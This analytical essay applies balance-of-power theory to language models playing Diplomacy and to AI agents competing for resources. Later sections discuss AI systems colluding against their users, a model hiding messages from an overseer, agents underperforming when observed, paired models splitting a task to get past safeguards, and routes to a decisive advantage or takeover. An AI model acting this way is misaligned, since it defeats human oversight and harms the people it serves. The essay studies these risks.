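Most of what scholars believed about the balance of power came from a few centuries of European history. To broaden the evidence, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, examined eight cases that together cover more than 2,000 years, including Assyria and its neighbors, the Greek city-states, Rome, ancient India, ancient China and East Asia before 1900. They concluded that the evidence is inconsistent with any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance. In Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), *The Balance of Power in World History*, which covers the cases at greater length, they judged balanced and unbalanced systems to be roughly equally common.

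Classic failures of balancing include Qin's conquest of the other Chinese states by 221 BC and Rome's rise to rule the whole Mediterranean. In Wohlforth and colleagues' account, threatened states often failed to combine because each hoped that others would take on the burden, or because they were unsure who the real threat was. Whether a conqueror could keep its gains depended heavily on its ability to govern them. A kingdom that can plunder its neighbors but cannot tax them gains little strength from conquering them.

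This is strong evidence against Morgenthau's claim that a balance arises by necessity. It bears less directly on the formal models, because a judgment that one state dominated a system does not show what share of resources it held when the others last had a chance to stop it. If Qin already held more than half at that point, its success is what the models predict. If it held 30 percent, its success shows that a state with less than half can take over when its victims do not cooperate, which the far-sighted actors in the models would not allow. The importance of good administration does contradict one of the models' basic assumptions, that a unit of resources is worth as much to the conqueror as to its former owner.

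Systems of three powers come closest to the simplest case in the models, in which every actor can survive as long as none has more than half of the resources. In *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, Motin (2024) examined three such systems: the kingdoms that succeeded Alexander's empire in the eastern Mediterranean during the third century BC, the Three Kingdoms of China in the third century AD, and the last phase of China's Northern and Southern Dynasties in the sixth. He found that the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest, which agrees with the traditional theory. He also argued that systems of three are more warlike than those of two or of many, and that when one of the three suddenly declines, the other two race to seize what they can. This race is hard to reconcile with Wagner's view that three is the most stable number, because in the model each of the two stronger states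 should see that the declining one is its only protection from the other.

Both Chinese systems ended with a single ruler. In the Three Kingdoms, the strongest state may have held more than half of the resources for most of the period. Surviving census records list about 4.4 million people in Wei, 2.3 million in Wu and 0.9 million in Shu, which gives Wei 58 percent. Wei did not conquer Shu until 263, more than forty years after the Han dynasty ended, and Wu lasted until 280. The 58 percent is rough because the records come from different years and missed many people. If it is accurate, two weaker states held out for decades against a predominant one. Mountains protected Shu and the Yangtze protected Wu, and if attackers needed one and a half times the defenders' strength, the threshold for conquest would have been 60 percent.

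The claim that inessential actors vanish has had the least systematic attention, although data on it exist. Tanisha Fazal, in *State Death* (2007), observed that half of the countries on a map from 1816 no longer exist, and found that states lying between two rivals were especially likely to disappear. In a model with transferable resources, a small actor between two rivals can be the most secure, as actor 3 was with its 80 units, because both rivals want its support. In Fazal's cases, each rival had a reason to seize the state between them before the other did. Violent state deaths also became rare after 1945, though the division of power did not make small states any more necessary to winning coalitions. Fazal attributes the decline to an international norm against conquest, which resembles collective security more than a balance of power.

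Daniel Nexon reviewed four recent books on the subject. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), he concluded that the stronger versions of the theory could not survive the combined arguments and evidence. He thought a weaker version could, but only by separating Waltz's mechanisms from his predictions about how whole systems turn out. A similar separation already existed in the formal models of the 1980s, which describe what actors can do to one another but need further assumptions to predict whether the actors will do it.

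### Simulated worlds

Researchers can run an artificial history on a computer thousands of times, then change one rule, run it again and compare the results. In a typical simulation, states occupy the squares of a grid, follow fixed rules about whom to attack, and gain or lose territory. Pepinsky (2005), in *From Agents to Outcomes*, reviewed this work and gave an idealized example in which each state chooses a neighbor according to the ratio of their resources, attacks it, and wins with a probability of one half. The winner takes the loser's square, and the process repeats.

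If states conquer one another whole, never break apart and never stop fighting, their number can only fall, and every run ends with one ruler, however resources were divided at the start. How often one actor takes over in a simulation therefore depends mainly on how the rules stop wars.

| Rule | How often one actor takes over |
|---|---|
| Two actors fight, each wins in proportion to its strength, and the winner absorbs the loser | Always: actor 1 in 40% of runs, actor 2 in 35%, actor 3 in 25% |
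| The same, but the larger actor always wins and each pair is equally likely to fight | Always: actor 1 in 67% of runs, actor 2 in 33% |
| The larger side wins, but the third actor always defends the victim | Never |
| Actors fight alone, and attack only with more than twice the target's strength | Never |

Under the first rule, passing half of all resources gives an actor no special advantage. An actor that starts with 5 percent of all resources ends up with everything in 5 percent of runs, and one that starts with 51 percent does so in 51 percent, because wars under this rule leave each actor's average holdings unchanged. Under the second rule, larger actors have an advantage again, and the smallest actor is destroyed every time because no rule allows anyone to help it.

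Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll, in *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990), simulated a far richer version of such a world, with many small states that could ally as well as fight. They asked which rules of conduct let a system of several states endure and which states survived in it. A system can endure while most of its members disappear, as when it shrinks from dozens of states to four. Under the formal models' stricter definition of system stability, the loss of even one actor is a failure.

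In *Emergent Polarity* (1994), Lars-Erik Cederman simulated states that grow by conquest and observed how many large powers emerged. He found that strong defenses and defensive alliances, which should protect the weak, could under some conditions make a takeover by a single state more likely. This may be because they also stop the leader's rivals from growing large enough to resist it. Similarly, in the earlier example, a defender's advantage of 2 deprived actor 3 of its only means of splitting its enemies.

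Pepinsky's main doubt about this field was whether its findings would hold if the models were specified differently. An engineer simulating airflow over a wing can take the rules from physics. A political scientist has no such source and must choose what a state is, what it wants and when it attacks. Pepinsky thought that researchers who built simulations had made these choices while ignoring long debates over them. The four rules in the table illustrate this danger on a small scale. Each is defensible, but their results range from certain empire to permanent independence. Simulations are therefore better at showing which rules matter than at estimating how often a real system would fall to one actor.

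### Language models playing Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is unusually close to the models in this literature. Seven players compete for 34 supply centers, which support their armies and fleets. The stronger side wins each clash, equal sides block each other, and there are no dice. A player wins outright with 18 centers, the smallest number above half. A leader stuck at 17 can face opponents who hold the other 17 and cannot be dislodged, much like the resting point in the 1986 model. Players negotiate privately before each move, and no rule makes them keep their word.

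Diplomacy differs greatly from Niou and Ordeshook's model in geography, since a unit can support only neighboring units, and in timing. *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (2025) formalizes the game as one where pairs of players make private, non-binding agreements and then all players submit their orders simultaneously, so coalitions can change every round. In Niou and Ordeshook's five steps, a partner deserts before the attack, so the victim can prepare, whereas a Diplomacy player learns of a betrayal when the units move. The game is also far too large to solve. Each unit has 26 valid orders on average, so 34 units have roughly 10⁴⁸ combinations of orders in a single turn.

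Meta's Cicero (2022) combined a language model for conversation with a separate component for strategic reasoning, and it competed successfully against people at Diplomacy. More recent work lets general-purpose language models play on their own. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software for any language model to play the full game with negotiation, and includes two case studies of games between models of unequal ability.

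In one of the two games, the model Kimi-K2 played France and a smaller model, Devstral-Small, played Italy. In the autumn of 1906 on the game's calendar, France demanded that Italy pull back two armies and threatened to turn its full strength on Italy if it refused. Italy kept to everything the two had agreed, but France invaded anyway in the spring of 1908. In the other game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and gave way to aggressive demands from OpenAI's o3, which played Russia. Russia had eliminated Turkey by the autumn of 1905.

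In these games, strong players extract concessions from weak ones and then destroy them. This does not show that the concessions in the 1986 model would fail, because there a payment protects the payer only if it brings the leader to half of all resources and leaves the other actors just able to hold it there. Italy's withdrawal did neither, since it gave France no resources and weakened Italy's own defense. "Stronger" refers to the skill of the model playing, not its share of the board, so the cases cannot show how behavior changes as a player approaches 18 centers. The two games were chosen as illustrations, and newer models have since replaced all the ones involved.

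Training might teach agents to combine against a common threat. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that learn Diplomacy by playing it. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recognizable features, to generate hypotheses about what changes during training. One hypothesis is that agents increasingly build alliances around a shared adversary, with talk of "us" and "them". Another is that they increasingly offer specific concessions in return for specific commitments, which would be a basis for the payments in the 1986 model. Neither hypothesis is established, and a shared adversary need not be the strongest player, since two large players that agree to carve up a small one also have a shared adversary.

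*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites earlier findings that prompts can turn language models from cooperative negotiators into adversarial ones without retraining. It also notes that much of the work on Diplomacy focuses on who wins and pays little attention to the negotiation itself. The negotiation is the most informative part for studying the balance of power, because a final score does not show whether the weaker players tried to combine and failed, or never tried.

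### Language models as advisers and states

Other researchers ask language models directly for decisions in international politics. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) presents scenarios and records whether a model recommends balancing, bandwagoning, buck-passing or power maximization, in which a state tries to become the hegemon itself. It defines balancing as building up one's own strength or joining alliances in response to a rising power, without specifying that power's share of resources. The same recommendation therefore counts as balancing whether the rising power has 20 percent of all resources or 60. In the formal models, joining an alliance against it would be sensible at 20 percent but hopeless at 60. The language model also only recommends a move and does not face the other states' responses.

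*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) has language models act over several rounds in a dispute about sovereignty over Greenland, with the pressure coming from inside an alliance. It reports 3,604 completed games, 93.9 percent of the number planned, and 108,120 recorded actions. At 30 actions per game, this is enough to observe early escalation and immediate reciprocity but not whether cooperation lasts. Coverage was uneven in some combinations of model, condition and language. The setting resembles the formal models' problem of a powerful partner that may turn on a weaker one, but the paper tests how language models behave under coercion, not whether the others outweigh the leader.

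The study's own caveats apply to most experiments of this kind. A language model playing a president reproduces patterns in its training data of how presidents are expected to behave, rather than thinking as a president does. The researchers are therefore estimating a property of a particular model in a particular role, and different models have different tendencies. If a model playing a small country joins an alliance against a large one, it may have weighed the resources, or it may be repeating a pattern common in history books. A test of the balance-of-power models has to distinguish between these explanations, for instance by giving the same numbers to players described as states, players described as companies, and players with no description.

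*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) comes closer to international relations theory, since it tests how agents respond to structural features central to that theory. The researchers read the agents' private reasoning as well as their public messages, and examined how agents used messages to signal their intentions and to construct informal rules and institutions. If the reasoning a model writes down can be trusted, such records could help to distinguish the two equilibria that Niou and Ordeshook found in the same game. In both, an agent should refuse to join an attack, but under a balance of power it refuses because it fears its partner, and under collective security because it expects the others to punish it.

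None of these experiments tests the half mark directly. They vary the model, the role, the language or the prompt, but none moves a leader's share of resources from just below half to just above it while holding everything else constant. The formal models make precise predictions for such a test. Four agents, free to ally, transfer resources and break promises, could start with 150, 70, 70 and 10 units in some games and with 100, 100, 90 and 10 in others. The smallest agent should survive in the first set and be at risk in the second, although the leader is much stronger in the first. Raising the leader from 150 to 160, with 65 each for the two middle agents, should end the independence of all three others. If the weaker agents combined against the leader equally often in every version, they would be following a rule about strong opponents and largely ignoring the arithmetic of coalitions.

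## What the threshold implies for AI agents of unequal capability

A test that moved an AI agent's share of resources from just below half to just above it would first need a way to measure that share. Niou and colleagues represent everything that makes a state strong with a single number. For an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, at least five things could count as resources: computing power, the number of copies it can run, the ability of each copy, money, and access to physical systems such as factories or power grids.

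Some of these can be converted into others. An agent can use money to rent computing power, and use that power to run more copies or to let a few copies work longer on each problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, suggests that performance may come to depend more directly on what users pay, because newer systems do better when they use more computing power on each answer.

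The conversion is rough, though. Suppose agent A runs 60 copies on 60 units of computing power, and agent B runs 4 copies, each more capable than any of A's, on 40 units. If they compete at sending messages or trying passwords, where many small efforts add up, A is far ahead. If the contest depends on solving a single problem that only B's copies can solve, B wins however many copies A adds. Comparing the European powers before 1914 posed the same difficulty, since Russia had more soldiers and Germany produced more steel.

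The arithmetic of shares and essential agents below follows from the models' definitions and is not a finding of the writers on AI.

### How computing power is divided

Computing power is the easiest of the five to measure. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much of it five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. The unit is one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

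| Developer | Estimate (thousand H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 10% |

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, and OpenAI used less than three times as much computing power as the fifth developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power at 10 to 15 percent, and the five developers' combined share at probably under half. By this measure, no developer is close to predominant.

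Suppose the five developers were the only actors. Half of their total is about 3,064. OpenAI and Anthropic together have 2,933, and adding SpaceXAI would be enough to reach half, so even the smallest developer is essential. But if Google DeepMind had 2,500 and OpenAI 1,600, both inside Epoch's ranges, SpaceXAI would be inessential, because no group of the others that fell short of half could reach it by adding SpaceXAI. These companies compete for customers and do not seize one another's chips, so the result does not affect them. Agents whose safety did depend on such figures could not tell from public estimates whether they were essential.

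No actor is predominant when computing power is counted by user, but one can be when it is counted by owner. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and can use it only as long as the owners allow. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* ranks Google first among them. The five are predominant if they are treated as one bloc, and the United States is predominant if computing power is counted by the owners' home country.

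### Whether AI agents fit the models' assumptions

In the basic model, every actor knows what resources the others hold. States cannot easily hide an army, but a developer can start or stop thousands of copies of an agent in minutes, and an agent can perform below its ability when someone is watching. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that agents that are easy to create, destroy and run remotely will by default earn little trust. It also mentions that agents may have an advantage over states, because others could in theory read an agent's code or run it on test cases to predict what it will do. Researchers have shown in theory that this reduces mistrust, but the method has not yet been put to practical use.

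Actors in the models can also transfer resources to one another. Digital payments take seconds, which weakens Wagner's objection that a partner would interrupt the payment to the leader. But an agent that shares skills or software keeps them. Suppose three agents hold 40, 35 and 25 units, and agent 3 saves itself by bringing agent 1 up to half of the total. A transfer of 10 units would be enough. If agent 3 instead copies a useful tool to agent 1, the total grows, so the tool has to be worth 20 units, which brings agent 1 to 60 out of 120. Agent 3 keeps all 25 of its units, but if the tool turns out to be worth 21, agent 1 is predominant and agent 3 cannot take the tool back.

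A coalition's strength is not simply the sum of its members' strengths. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024) that paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that has fewer safeguards. Single models succeeded in producing vulnerable code less than 3 percent of the time, but the pair succeeded 43 percent of the time when the researchers split the work between them. A coalition of agents with different skills might therefore beat a leader with more than half of the computing power.

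Coalitions can also be worth less than the sum of their members. In an experiment in the same survey, researchers trained one version of the language model GPT-3.5 to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. Although both had the same goal of letting the ambulance through, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained versions. Defenders that have never worked together may coordinate just as poorly at first, whatever their total strength.

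AI agents may be able to make binding agreements more easily than states can. Wagner's finding about such agreements suggests that this would not necessarily help weak agents. If a strong agent could write into its code an unbreakable promise never to attack its partner, the partner would lose its main reason to refuse to join it against a third agent.

The refusal to help a partner gain more than half of all resources also depends on the rule that no gain is worth a chance of elimination. An AI agent may have a stored copy that its developer can restart after any defeat. An agent that cares mainly about some goal might not mind being eliminated if a stronger agent with a similar goal took over. Either kind of agent would be more willing than a government to help a partner past half.

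### Copies that act as one

Suppose that 100 equally capable agents each hold 1 percent of all resources. If they are independent, every one of them is essential, since any 50 of the others need one more to hold a majority. If 60 of them run the same model and always act alike, they are in effect one actor with 60 percent of resources, and the other 40 cannot stop it, although no agent is stronger than any other.

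Copies of an agent can act alike without exchanging messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* discusses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent facing a copy of itself might reason that the copy will make the same choice, and so cooperate. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. The driving experiment gives modest evidence that copies can coordinate without communicating, because the untrained versions nearly always cleared a path. Retraining on different conventions was enough to disrupt this coordination, which suggests a way to prevent it.

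Sixty copies that reason alike and predict one another well may still pursue different goals if they work for sixty rival owners. The bloc is predominant only if at least 51 of its 60 members, or 85 percent, act together. If 10 break away and join the others, the two sides are equal.

Copying can endanger small agents well before any bloc has close to half of the total resources. Suppose three models run 30 copies each, and 10 agents are independent. Any two of the large blocs have 60 agents together and can win, while one bloc joined by all 10 independents has only 40. The independents therefore belong to no minimal winning coalition, and they have lost the protection that each of them had when all 100 agents were separate.

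Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point about the number of actors in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He said that if there are one to five companies, each running a million copies of each of its best one to three AI systems, there are "basically 10 minds" that get to decide almost everything. The number may be even lower, depending on why the systems act alike. If each company trains all its models towards the same ends, those models may count as one actor, and what looked like ten actors may be five.

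### When the smallest agent stops mattering

Compare two divisions among five agents, neither of which has a leader near half.

| Division | Agents 1 and 4 together | Is agent 5 essential? |
|---|---|---|
| 34, 25, 20, 15, 6 | 49 | Yes |
| 36, 25, 20, 15, 4 | 51 | No |

In the first division, agents 1 and 4 fall just short of a majority, and agent 5 can give them one. If agents 1, 2 and 3 threatened to divide agent 5's 6 units, agent 5 could propose that agents 1 and 4 take resources from agents 2 and 3 instead. Agent 1 would gain more from this than from a third of 6 units. In the second division, agents 1 and 4 can win without agent 5. Agent 5 can't give any other group a majority either, since agents 2 and 3 have 45 units together and its 4 would bring them only to 49.

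The result holds even when agents cannot transfer resources. Under the rules of Acemoglu and colleagues, where each agent's power is fixed, the ruling coalition in the first division is agents 2, 3 and 5, with 51 units. In the second division, those three have only 49 units, so the ruling coalition is agents 2, 3 and 4. The smallest agent is included when it has 6 units and expelled when it has 4, and the leader is expelled both times.

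*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses the term agentic inequality for the gap between people with strong AI agents, or many of them, and people with weak agents or none. Stronger agents might persuade, outbargain or exploit weaker ones in ways that are hard to regulate, which could lead to a world where "might makes right". The remedies the paper lists include public subsidies for access to AI and agents built to withstand the strategies of stronger ones.

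The second division suggests that a subsidy can be too small to matter. If agent 5 receives one extra unit, it has 5 of 101 units, and agents 1 and 4 still have a majority without it. If it receives two, the total is 102, so agents 1 and 4 have exactly half and need a partner again. The second unit makes agent 5 essential, although it barely changes what agent 5 could do on its own.

People can be in agent 5's position too. Kokotajlo said in the interview that whoever controls all the AIs in the future will not need humans. In the models' terms, he is predicting that humans will become inessential. They are essential now because they own the chips, run the power stations and sign the contracts, and any coalition of AI agents that wanted to rule would need some of these. Whether people are essential depends less on their number than on whether they hold something that turns a losing group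 into a winning one. Inessential actors may still survive, because Horowitz's bystanders may defend a victim they don't need, and so may actors that keep a collective security agreement.

### Many systems that fail to collude

In the discussion so far, coalitions have been a way for weak AI agents to resist strong ones. Writers on AI safety more often worry that AI systems might form coalitions against the people who use them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls unwanted cooperation between AI systems "collusion".

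In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Eric Drexler argues that people can design AI systems in ways that prevent collusion. The essay adapts a section of his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence* about question-answering systems, possibly superhuman, that might try to deceive their users. Collusion is easier, he argues, when there are few actors, they are similar and communicate freely, they make repeated decisions that everyone can observe, and a plot can survive some defections. The opposite conditions disrupt collusion, and he thinks engineers would often choose them anyway. Someone who wants good answers will have several different systems compete to propose them and other systems look for mistakes, with limited channels between them, and any one critic might expose a deception. Drexler concludes that people can safely apply many untrusted systems to hard problems, including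 AI safety.

His argument relies on a threshold much higher than half. A coalition needs only a majority to conquer, but a deception fails if a single honest critic speaks up and people listen. If each of ten systems is independently 90 percent likely to go along with a plot, the chance that all ten do is about 35 percent.

| | The plot needs all ten | The plot needs six of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ten systems that decide independently | 35% | 99.8% |
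| Ten copies that decide as one | 90% | 90% |

Independence among AI agents protects people from a plot that needs every agent, but not from one that needs only a majority. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest where people control the consequences, such as when they ask for advice and can compare answers. It is weaker for agents that can act directly on the world, because a majority may not be deterred by what the rest reveal.

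*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors and by 9 percent across all markets with competition. This fits Drexler's view that collusion gets harder as the number of actors grows. But the survey also describes an experiment in which Motwani and colleagues (2024) asked one language model to hide a message from an equally capable overseer. GPT-4 succeeded 26 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 18 percent, and GPT-2 never, which suggests that limits on communication will become harder to enforce as models improve. Similar agents may not need messages at all if they can predict one another's choices, so diversity among agents probably matters more than restricting their communication.

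In models of the balance of power, weak agents that want to stop a leader need to do many of the same things as conspirators, a complication Drexler does not discuss. They need to communicate freely, observe one another's moves, remember past behavior and expect to meet again. Making collusion among AI agents nearly impossible would therefore also leave them unable to combine against one that had grown too strong. People would then have to do the balancing themselves, and would need enough resources to do it.

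### From a lead to a decisive advantage

Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient to enable its holder to achieve "complete world domination". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes the definition and describes related ideas about states, such as the "robust military superiority" that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hoped the United States would gain.

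Like predominance, Bostrom's concept describes what an actor could do, whether or not it does it. The two coincide in the basic model but differ when the assumptions change. If attackers need twice the defenders' strength, an agent with 60 percent of all resources has no decisive advantage. If an agent can defeat its opponents one at a time, it may have a decisive advantage with far less than half of all resources.

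If one agent gained a majority of resources, the result might be a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It is the opposite of anarchy in the political science sense. A singleton does not have to arise by conquest. Agents that kept a collective security agreement so strictly that nobody could ever break it might arguably form one, even if none of them held half of the resources.

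An actor might also reach a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could grow faster than all others combined. Such a country would dominate without breaking any international norm. One of his two arguments relies on superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising.

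An invented example shows why this matters for a leader with a head start. The leader has an economy of 1, and everyone else has a combined economy of 3. The leader's economy doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, then in half a year. The others go through the same doublings, starting two years later.

| Year | Leader's share if growth accelerates | Leader's share if every doubling takes four years |
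|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 32% | 32% |
| 6 | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 49% | 32% |
| 7.5 | 61% | 32% |

A two-year head start brings a one-time gain if growth is steady, but if growth accelerates, the gain keeps increasing and the leader passes half soon after the seventh year. In year 4, nobody could tell the two cases apart from the shares alone. Some bottleneck must stop the acceleration before year 8, when growth in the example would become infinite. The dispute is over whether it does so before the leader reaches half.

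Davidson explicitly sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force to stop the leader. In the models of preventive war, that possibility is the most important factor until the leader reaches half. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* claims that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a large enough head start, of years or perhaps months, and if the rest of the world neither attacked it nor cut off most of its trade. The commenter also expects secrets to leak less once AI systems do the research, because few humans will know anything worth stealing.

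Not everyone expects a lead to last. A report from RAND, an American research organization, contrasts two views of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people. On one view, rivals imitate and invest until the lead disappears, and only the speed is uncertain. On the other, AGI might let a leader entrench itself permanently. The first view implies that the leader's growth advantage, which the formula uses to calculate the time needed to reach half of all resources, shrinks before the leader gets there. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note on what might follow when a company, country or coalition builds AGI, includes the possibility that not much happens, because bottlenecks are severe and competitors soon catch up.

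Epoch AI estimates, for example, that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. If a developer with 12.5 percent of the world's computing power doubled its amount relative to everyone else's each year, it would have half in less than three years. But Epoch AI points out that once the top developers use much of the world's supply, they can't grow much faster than total chip production. A developer that rents its chips would also need the owners' consent each time it expanded.

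A leader might also try to keep the others from combining. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* recounts Amodei's proposal that a leading coalition share the benefits of powerful AI with more and more countries in return for their support. This reverses the transfer in the 1986 model, since the strong give resources to the weak. Doing so takes fewer resources than fighting them and removes the partners that a coalition against the leader would need.

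### Committing first

A strong agent may not want to conquer anyone if it can get what it wants by threats. *The Commitment Races problem*, which Kokotajlo published in 2019, concerns agents that choose actions purely by their expected consequences. He argues that such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and also cowards, because they yield to credible threats unless their reputation matters more. The first to bind itself to a demand therefore has a large advantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other has to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

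Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect worse from AI than from people. An AI agent may be able to commit itself by altering its own code, and others might find that commitment easier to believe. Some AI bullies may also be harder to retaliate against. In his example of a disaster, two agents each decide early to punish bullying severely but disagree about what counts as bullying.

Agents can go to war over a small disagreement about fair shares. Suppose two agents divide 100 units. Agent A's satisfaction rises in proportion to its share, while agent B's rises with the square root of its share, so each further unit matters less to B. Of two standard formulas for fair division, the Nash bargaining solution gives A about 67 units and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 62. If A has committed to fight for its Nash share, and B has committed to punish any demand above A's Kalai–Smorodinsky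 share, they go to war over about 5 units.

Kokotajlo described his claims as strong but weakly held, and he was not certain that the problem is a big one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would avoid the problem. Within days, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw and fell back on the narrower claim that the proposal keeps a small overlap between commitments from becoming a disaster.

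The balance-of-power models suggest that the other agents could also respond by punishing coercion together. For example, suppose five agents hold 34, 25, 20, 15 and 6 units. Agent 1 rewrites its code so that it must attack any agent that refuses to hand over 5 units, and then demands 5 units from agent 4. Agent 4 loses if it fights alone, with 15 units against 34. But it has 35 with agent 3 and 66 with all the others, so punishment is feasible.

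The others may still decline to help. If agent 4 pays, agent 1 has 39, which threatens nobody else immediately, and agents 2 and 3 avoid spending resources on a war. But if agent 1 repeats the demand against different victims, it reaches 44 and then 49, leaving the others with 51 between them. They can then win only if almost all of them fight with everything they have. One more payment makes agent 1 predominant. Each time the others let a small demand pass, a later defense needs more of them to fight.

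*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives a reason not to assume that AI agents would manage this joint action. It describes a test by Piatti and colleagues (2024) in which groups of language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of cases. An agent that can overfish and one that can stay out of a war are both tempted to leave the sacrifice to others, although the two situations differ and the models tested are now old.

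The defenders also have to trust one another after the victory. Agents 2, 3 and 4 are fairly well placed to do so because none of them has more resources than the other two combined, and this would still be true if they divided agent 1's resources evenly.

Timing is a harder problem, because a threat to punish deters only an agent that can still change its mind. Once agent 1 has rewritten its code to bind itself to a demand, the others can only give in or fight. To prevent the demand, they have to announce credibly beforehand that they will act together against any agent that binds itself in this way. This puts them in the race to commit too. They would do better to agree on a definition of coercion first, so that they do not end up like Kokotajlo's two agents.

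Automatic punishment would solve the problem of agents that stay out, but it can be triggered by mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes the Soviet system Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership was incapacitated, and an American missile defense system that shot down a British plane in 2003 after its operators trusted it. Suppose that four agents guard against coercion and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year. If any single alarm starts a war, the chance of a mistaken war is almost 4 percent a year. If three of the four must agree, and their errors are independent, the chance falls to about one in 250,000. If the four are copies that make the same mistakes, it is 1 percent under either rule.

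*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that an agent can build a reputation for carrying out threats at a loss to itself only if it accepts the losses and can escape later punishment, and suggests that this may often be a poor strategy. In the basic model, an agent with more than half of all resources can always escape punishment. If agent 1 has 54 units, the other four agents cannot defeat it even if they trust each other completely and time their actions perfectly.

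The other agents may still be able to weaken the leader. If agent 1 rents 20 of its 54 units of computing power from agent 2, and agent 2 takes them back, agent 1 has 34 units against the others' 66. This works only while agent 2 can switch off the machines or use them itself, and an agent that foresaw this would presumably acquire its own hardware before making demands. The others can also refuse to yield when the leader wants something it cannot take by force, such as the continued work of people or agents, which it would lose by destroying them.
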